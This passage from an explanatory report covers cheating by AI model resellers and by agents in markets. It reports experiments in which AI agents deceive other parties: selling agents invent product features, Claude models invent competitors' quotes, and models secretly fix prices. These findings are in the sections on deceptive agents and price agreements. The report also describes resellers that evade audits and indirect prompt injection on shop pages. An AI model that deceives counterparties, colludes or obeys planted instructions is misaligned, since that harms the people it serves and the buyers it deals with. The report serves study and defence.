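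A bot's view of an ad is worthless to the advertiser, but a customer who gets a cheaper model than they paid for may still receive equally good answers to easy questions, and so has less reason to become suspicious. On the other hand, the customer can read every answer, whereas an advertiser rarely sees the page where its ad ran. The customer can also send the same questions to the model's maker and compare the answers, unless they use a reseller because the maker does not serve their country.

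### Comparing the answers

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this and other checks in the laboratory. Models often gave the correct family name but rarely the correct size, and a hidden instruction could make them give a false name.

A statistical comparison is harder to fool. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the customer collects many answers from the reseller and many from a trusted copy. The customer measures how much the two sets differ, then pools all the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets. If the original difference is larger than 95 percent of the differences between the random splits, the original sets probably came from different sources.

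This works best when the substitute is very different from the original model. A seller can also save money by running the right model at lower numerical precision, which requires less memory. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the statistical test detected lower-precision copies of small models less than 20 percent of the time. It worked better with a larger model, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the lower-precision copy, it flagged the seller about as often as it would flag an honest one.

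Honest sellers can also fail tests that compare their models with the originals. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match the originals. But Cai and colleagues note that even reputable hosts' answers can differ considerably from a reference copy's because their software runs the model differently, so these results don't show that the 11 services cheated.

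An audit can also flag the right model when its settings have changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that in tests, an auditing method called IRIS flagged a different model 78 percent of the time. IRIS flagged the right model only 8 percent of the time after a small change in how randomly the model chose its words, but 61 percent of the time after a large change in how much the model reasoned before answering.

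The customer has to pay for both sets of answers or, if the model is open for anyone to download, run it themselves. *One Token Is Enough* proposes comparing one-token answers to an everyday question, which is cheaper.

### Asking questions that cheap models get wrong

A customer can also test a resold model with questions that the advertised model usually answers correctly and cheaper ones usually don't. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, chose 25 such questions for each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and asked each question five times. They then simulated mixtures of answers from the advertised model and from substitutes to measure how often the test would detect the substitution.

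| Substitute and advertised model | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sold as Claude Opus 5 | 94% detected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sold as GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna sold as GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

The reseller in the earlier example starts to make money when it replaces a little less than a quarter of the answers. If it used GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, for those answers, it would pass this test 96 percent of the time. The true detection rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute models they then tried to detect.

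A test of this size is fairly cheap, although people may have to grade some of the answers. A thorough test costs more. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a public test for companies that host the open Kimi models. The test took about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each. Kimi's developers built the test after users complained of odd results, and they traced a significant portion of the complaints to incorrect settings.

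A reseller that recognizes test questions can send those to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. The test answers would then be genuine, but they wouldn't show which model handled the customer's other requests. The apps in SlopAds used a similar tactic, behaving normally for researchers. Test questions that resemble the customer's ordinary work are harder to recognize, but they may also be worse at distinguishing the models.

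### Proof from the hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software and model files in that area. Customers can compare this statement with a published code that identifies the genuine model, so they don't have to judge the model by its answers.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slowed a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip. The amount of text produced per second fell by less than 3 percent with 64 requests at a time and by about 15 percent with a single request.

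The larger obstacle is cooperation, because the host must offer this proof and somebody must publish a code for the genuine model. An outside reseller of a closed model such as Claude Opus 5 doesn't have the model's files, so it could only pass along proof from the company that runs the model.

The proof also has to cover each answer. A reseller that proves only that it has a genuine machine can use that machine for requests it suspects are tests and send the rest elsewhere. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that tie each request to its answer, even when several intermediaries handle it. Like the signed bid requests in ads.cert, these records would help only if companies adopted them. They also would not prove that the bill was right, since a company can sign a false token count.

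### What the 2026 audits found

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 shadow APIs in their study, not all 17, as Tom's Hardware reported. They checked eight models at each service by asking questions designed to draw out distinctive answers and finding the closest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (46 percent) matched the wrong model. In trials with known models, this method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services, so errors at that rate would explain less than one of the 11 mismatches.

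Not all 11 mismatches look like attempts to save money. The models advertised as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini matched the larger, more expensive GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two others matched a newer version of Google's Gemini Flash than the one advertised, and one matched a different release of the same DeepSeek model. The remaining six matched a weaker model or one that did less reasoning.

Even some of those six are uncertain. At two services, the method matched the supposed GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the supposed GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a difficult mathematics exam. GLM-4-9B would probably have done much worse, so the method may have identified the wrong substitute.

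The researchers also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three services but scored about 37 percent on a medical exam there, compared with 84 percent through Google. They suspect the services supplied the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways. They asked 55 questions five times each and trained software to recognize models from features of their answers, such as correctness, length and formatting. The software recognized 97 percent of the official GPT-5's answers. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent and was below 75 percent at four. The researchers set no pass mark, so these figures don't give a failure rate. A gateway serving the real model could also have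 a low share if it added its own instructions, because these could change the length and format of the answers.

A gateway can supply the right model and still overcharge for it. One charged 63 percent more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, although 90 percent of its GPT-4o answers matched that model.

The most recent audit, by Wu and colleagues in November 2026, covered 20 relays. Nine of them gave answers to the test questions that differed significantly from the official model's. Those nine were seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price and how much accuracy it lost, so paying more does not reliably protect buyers.

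The relays also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six of the nine again and two new ones. One relay's version of GPT-6 Astra matched the official model in the first round but scored 25 percentage points below it in the second. Some of its answers said that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, which suggests that an older model was answering part of the time.

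The researchers did not accuse any relay of substitution. Hidden instructions, stored answers or different settings could also have lowered the scores. One relay's deficit disappeared when they excluded questions the model had refused to answer.

The researchers also found unexplained charges. For one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and a relay counted 4,418. The relay may have added long instructions or inflated the count, but either way it charged for the extra tokens. Four relays also returned requests to use a tool after the researchers had disabled tools. The tool was a harmless placeholder, and this did not happen in the second round. But AI agents act by using tools, so an agent's own software should reject requests to use disabled tools.

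### Could model makers list their resellers?

Model makers could publish the web addresses of authorized resellers, much as publishers do in ads.txt, and some already publish part of this information. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network* names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud partners and links to a directory of consulting and services firms. Amazon lets its partners resell models from its Bedrock service, but Chen notes in *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* that limits apply to Anthropic's models. Opti9, one such partner, announced that it had passed Anthropic's separate approval process. A customer who learns of an approval from the reseller still has to confirm it with Anthropic.

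In June, OpenAI (2026) announced a three-tier partner network for companies that help sell and install its products. The announcement names some partners but does not list who may resell API access. Neither company's program works like ads.txt, which buyers' software can check before every purchase.

A complete list of authorized resellers would expose a company that falsely claimed to be one, but it would not show whether an authorized reseller sent each request to the right model, used the right settings or counted the tokens correctly. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* forbids deceptive practices by partners, which gives Anthropic grounds to act against a partner that cheats but does not help customers detect the cheating.

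A list of authorized sellers would also do little for people who already know that their seller is unofficial. Advertisers wanted to avoid unauthorized sellers, so Google could enforce ads.txt on their behalf. But many customers of shadow APIs choose them because the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country, and they buy directly from the seller, so no buying platform can block the purchase.

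Open models need a different kind of list, because anyone may be able to host them without approval. Kimi's developers plan to publish a leaderboard of how accurately different hosts run their models. Customers would learn more about quality from this than from a list of authorized companies, although the developers also sell access and would be rating their competitors. Zhang and colleagues found that several resellers had already put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but customers had no way to check whether the badges were true.

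## Experiments with deceptive agents in markets

An agent with a valid signature and the right permissions can still make false statements. Suppose a seller's agent tells the granola maker's agent that a picture is by an award-winning photographer, but the photographer has never won an award. The seller may have told its agent to lie. The agent may have made up the award to win the sale, even though the seller told it to be honest. Or the agent may have repeated a false claim from the seller's supplier.

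A false claim can reach the buyer in the same words and with the same valid signature whether the seller ordered it, the seller's agent invented it, or a supplier provided it. Buyers can rarely tell which happened, but the remedies differ. A fine may discourage sellers from ordering lies. If the agent invents claims, the seller needs a better model or a way to check the agent's listings. If a supplier provided the claim, someone has to trace it to that supplier, because punishing only the last agent in the chain leaves the supplier free to mislead others. Experimenters can tell these cases apart because they write the agents' instructions.

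### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how buying agents respond when sellers lie. For *Magentic Marketplace*, they built a simulated market in which some AI agents bought meals or contractors' services for invented customers, and others sold them for invented businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The buying agents had to search for sellers and ask them about prices and other details.

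A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer wanted. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and the plate costs $11 on average. The researchers valued a satisfied request at twice the average price, or $22. An agent that pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12 for its customer. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the meal has no value and the customer loses $10.

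The researchers then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. They tried fake awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors, and two kinds of fake instructions to the buying agent. Almost none of it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of it also failed on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the more forceful fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

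All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions, so a seller could win its business without lying, just by answering quickly. The researchers put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. In that case, the model chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

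When the number of sellers in the search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose offers sometimes arrived first.

These scores are for models from 2025. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 newer models run simulated businesses, and all of them negotiated better prices than their suppliers' opening quotes. They scored between 0.60 and 0.81, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest, on a scale where accepting the opening quote scores 0.50. These results are encouraging, but an agent can bargain well with one supplier and still fail to wait for offers from others.

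### Agents that invent claims

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told selling agents to be honest and then made them compete. The agents wrote listings for products from real brands' catalogs. Each agent saw its competitors' listings and some of the product's true features, and could add other features to its own listing. The researchers counted an added feature as invented if the full catalog record didn't support it.

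Under competitive pressure, the agents invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, depending on the model. These figures leave out features that an agent hadn't seen but guessed correctly. The researchers tried six wordings of the honesty instruction. Only a warning about the penalty for lying made a large difference, and only with two of the four models. Those two still invented 43 and 48 percent of the features they added.

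When buying agents compared an honest listing with a copy that had one invented feature, they chose the copy at least 80 percent of the time. An honest buying agent could then recommend the product to its principal and pass on the false claim.

The four models in this study were older, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3. *Toolflation* (2026) covers 20 markets in which AI agents buy software tools from other agents. The buyers ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the sellers ran on five models, including those two and Grok 4.6. *Toolflation* concludes that sellers still distort the market without being told to, by tailoring their text to AI buyers.

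Newer models can be more or less honest than earlier ones. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run simulated vending machine businesses and tells them to make as much money as possible. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive tactics that earlier Claude models had used. But its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes. A seller's good record with one model may therefore be of little use in predicting how honest its next model will be.

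### Secret price agreements

A buyer that collects three quotes usually assumes the sellers set their prices independently. In an Andon Labs test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street.

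GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar coordination. In other simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Broken truces hurt sellers but can help customers. If three sellers agree to charge $3 for a drink that would otherwise cost $2, customers overpay by $1 per drink until one seller undercuts the others. To measure the harm to customers, researchers would need to know how long the agreements lasted and how far they raised prices.

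Signed identities don't prevent collusion, because each seller can be exactly who it claims to be. Similar quotes don't prove collusion, since honest competition also pushes prices together. Andon Labs could read the agents' emails, but an ordinary buyer would see only the prices. The experiments were all simulations, and no real customer overpaid.

### Hidden instructions in shop pages

An honest agent can also act against its principal if it mistakes text on a web page for an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents attempts on live websites. One scam page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained hidden text telling AI ad reviewers to approve it. Another website tried to make visiting agents sign their users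 up for a paid plan.

If an agent obeyed, its signature would still be valid, and the purchase might be within the agent's spending limit. The limit would cap the loss, but the shop would see nothing unusual about the order.

It is much less clear how often these attempts succeed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which one had fooled an ad-checking system in use, and it rated the severity of attacks by what the attackers seemed to want. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that smaller models obeyed planted instructions up to 8 percent of the time when they received pages as plain text, and less often when the text kept the page's structure. Even a low success rate could be profitable, because hidden text costs almost nothing to add.

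Google and the security company Forcepoint have also found real examples of similar pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched a collection that gathers 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. In one, a website posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. The attackers also raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. These reports show that people are trying to trick agents, but not how much money the attackers have made.

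### Reputations for less than six cents

A buyer might look up a seller's ratings before trusting its claims. ERC-8004, the Ethereum developers' proposal for identifying and rating agents, lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its records from the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with an address for using the agent.

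An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can rate it from a new account. Reviewers also don't have to show that they have used the agent. At least 98.7 percent of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m and wants to reach an average of 90. If 100 is the highest rating, the number of perfect ratings it needs is

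k = n(90 − m) / (100 − 90)

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more, which would cost about one cent in total at the typical price on Base. The median agent needed only one, which cost from 0.3 cents on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum. The registry doesn't cap ratings at 100, so one enormous number could raise or ruin any average.

The researchers also found signs that people were already manipulating ratings. They flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. These groups made up 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. Shared funding is only a clue, because unrelated people can get their first money through the same service. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another. When the researchers removed the flagged ratings,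 87 percent of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left.

This is evidence of manipulation in a real system, but not of large losses. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it. ERC-8004's designers also warn against relying on a simple average and expect other services to produce better scores.

*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting it. The paper proposes limiting payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to a group. If honest agents have extended $50 of trust to a group of fake agents, the limit stays at $50 even if another thousand fake agents are created.

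### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

A false claim can also survive because each agent that handles it assumes checking it is another agent's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of agents that shared a goal and had no reason to deceive one another.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test used 100 patient records, 28 of them from people with sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the first goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so meeting that goal required an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to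 decide which mattered more.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's software did, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

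The agents' records suggest why. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it once they had noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task and less of it on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change anyone's work, helped more. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a safety document from the manager.

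The neglect probably also occurs in chains of separate companies. Some buyers of NewsJunkie's fake TV ads, for example, checked only the last seller. Each company also earns money when a sale goes through, which gives it a motive for neglect that these agents lacked.

The remedy is harder to apply to markets. In the study, a safety lead could open and change any file, but an ad exchange has no such power over a reseller's records. PwC spent more than a year getting the data when it tried to trace advertisers' money. Naming a responsible company would do little unless contracts also gave it access to the other companies' records and the power to stop a sale. A payment provider comes closest to having these powers because it can refuse to pay, but it sees the order but not the photograph. The study also covered only Claude models, so teams that mix models from several companies might behave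 differently.

### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | Evidence among agents | Evidence from advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Mixed results in simulations, and cheap fake ratings in a real registry | Cheats borrowed other sellers' good records through pooled accounts |
| Deposits | Fewer counterfeit sales in one simulated market | None in the cases covered here |
| Delayed payment | Little; buyers in *Diagon* could withhold up to half the price | Edelman's model of one affiliate network |
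| Random test purchases | Tests exposed poor AI model resellers but did not measure deterrence | Dhar's purchase of known bots exposed a weak filter |
| Monitoring | A safety lead helped teams, but reviewers did not reliably help | Filters caught many bots, but nobody knows what share they missed |

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a market that had only ratings with one that also had deposits. GPT-4o agents did all the buying and selling. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In the second market, a seller could back its claim about quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who challenged a false claim received the deposit, less a $1 fee.

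If buyers challenge a share p of the false claims that sellers have backed with deposits, the average profit from such a claim is

6 − 8p

If buyers challenge one in every four false claims, cheating earns $4, the same as honesty. If they challenge more often, honesty earns more.

With ratings alone, about 13 percent of sales were counterfeit. With deposits, the share fell to 3 percent, and both buyers and sellers did better overall. Ratings failed partly because sellers could plan around them. All the sellers in the ratings-only market told the researchers they intended to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and about 63 percent planned to return under a new identity.

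Deposits worked less well when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. On average there were 8 counterfeit sales with deposits and about 10 without, too small a difference to mean much with only five runs of each market. Buyers in the simulation always learned a product's true quality after paying, but advertisers often can't learn the true quality of what they bought.

Reputation can work better if bad ratings reduce sales and honest sellers aren't penalized for mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues assumed that 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so their system ignored complaint rates up to about 7.5 percent. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91 percent under a strong penalty that counted every complaint. The system also protected buyers by reducing the sales of sellers that lied.

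But losing sales barely changed what the selling agents wrote. They invented far fewer features only when their software also told them, after their score fell, to reconsider what they had been doing. A marketplace can impose the penalty, but it may not be able to make every seller add that instruction to its software.

Random test purchases could make deposits more effective. In the example from Lei and colleagues, raising the deposit from $8 to $40 would reduce the necessary rate of challenges from 25 to 5 percent. A marketplace could then secretly buy and inspect one product in 20 instead of relying on buyers to complain. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The larger deposit would require honest sellers to set aside ten times their profit on each sale, and the tests would have to look like ordinary purchases, as with resold AI models.

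The case for delayed payment also comes mainly from advertising. Edelman's condition should hold for agents too, if waiting makes the buyer more likely to find the fraud. But according to Xiong and colleagues, x402, a payment protocol for agents, settles payment as part of the service request. A buyer that wanted to delay payment would need another arrangement, such as a third party that holds the money.

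Monitoring has the same false-alarm problem as bot detection. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents to interview and test other agents, which would make monitoring cheaper. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the buying agents preferred listings with invented features. An AI inspector that only read the listing could make the same mistake, so it would need to check independent records or the product itself.
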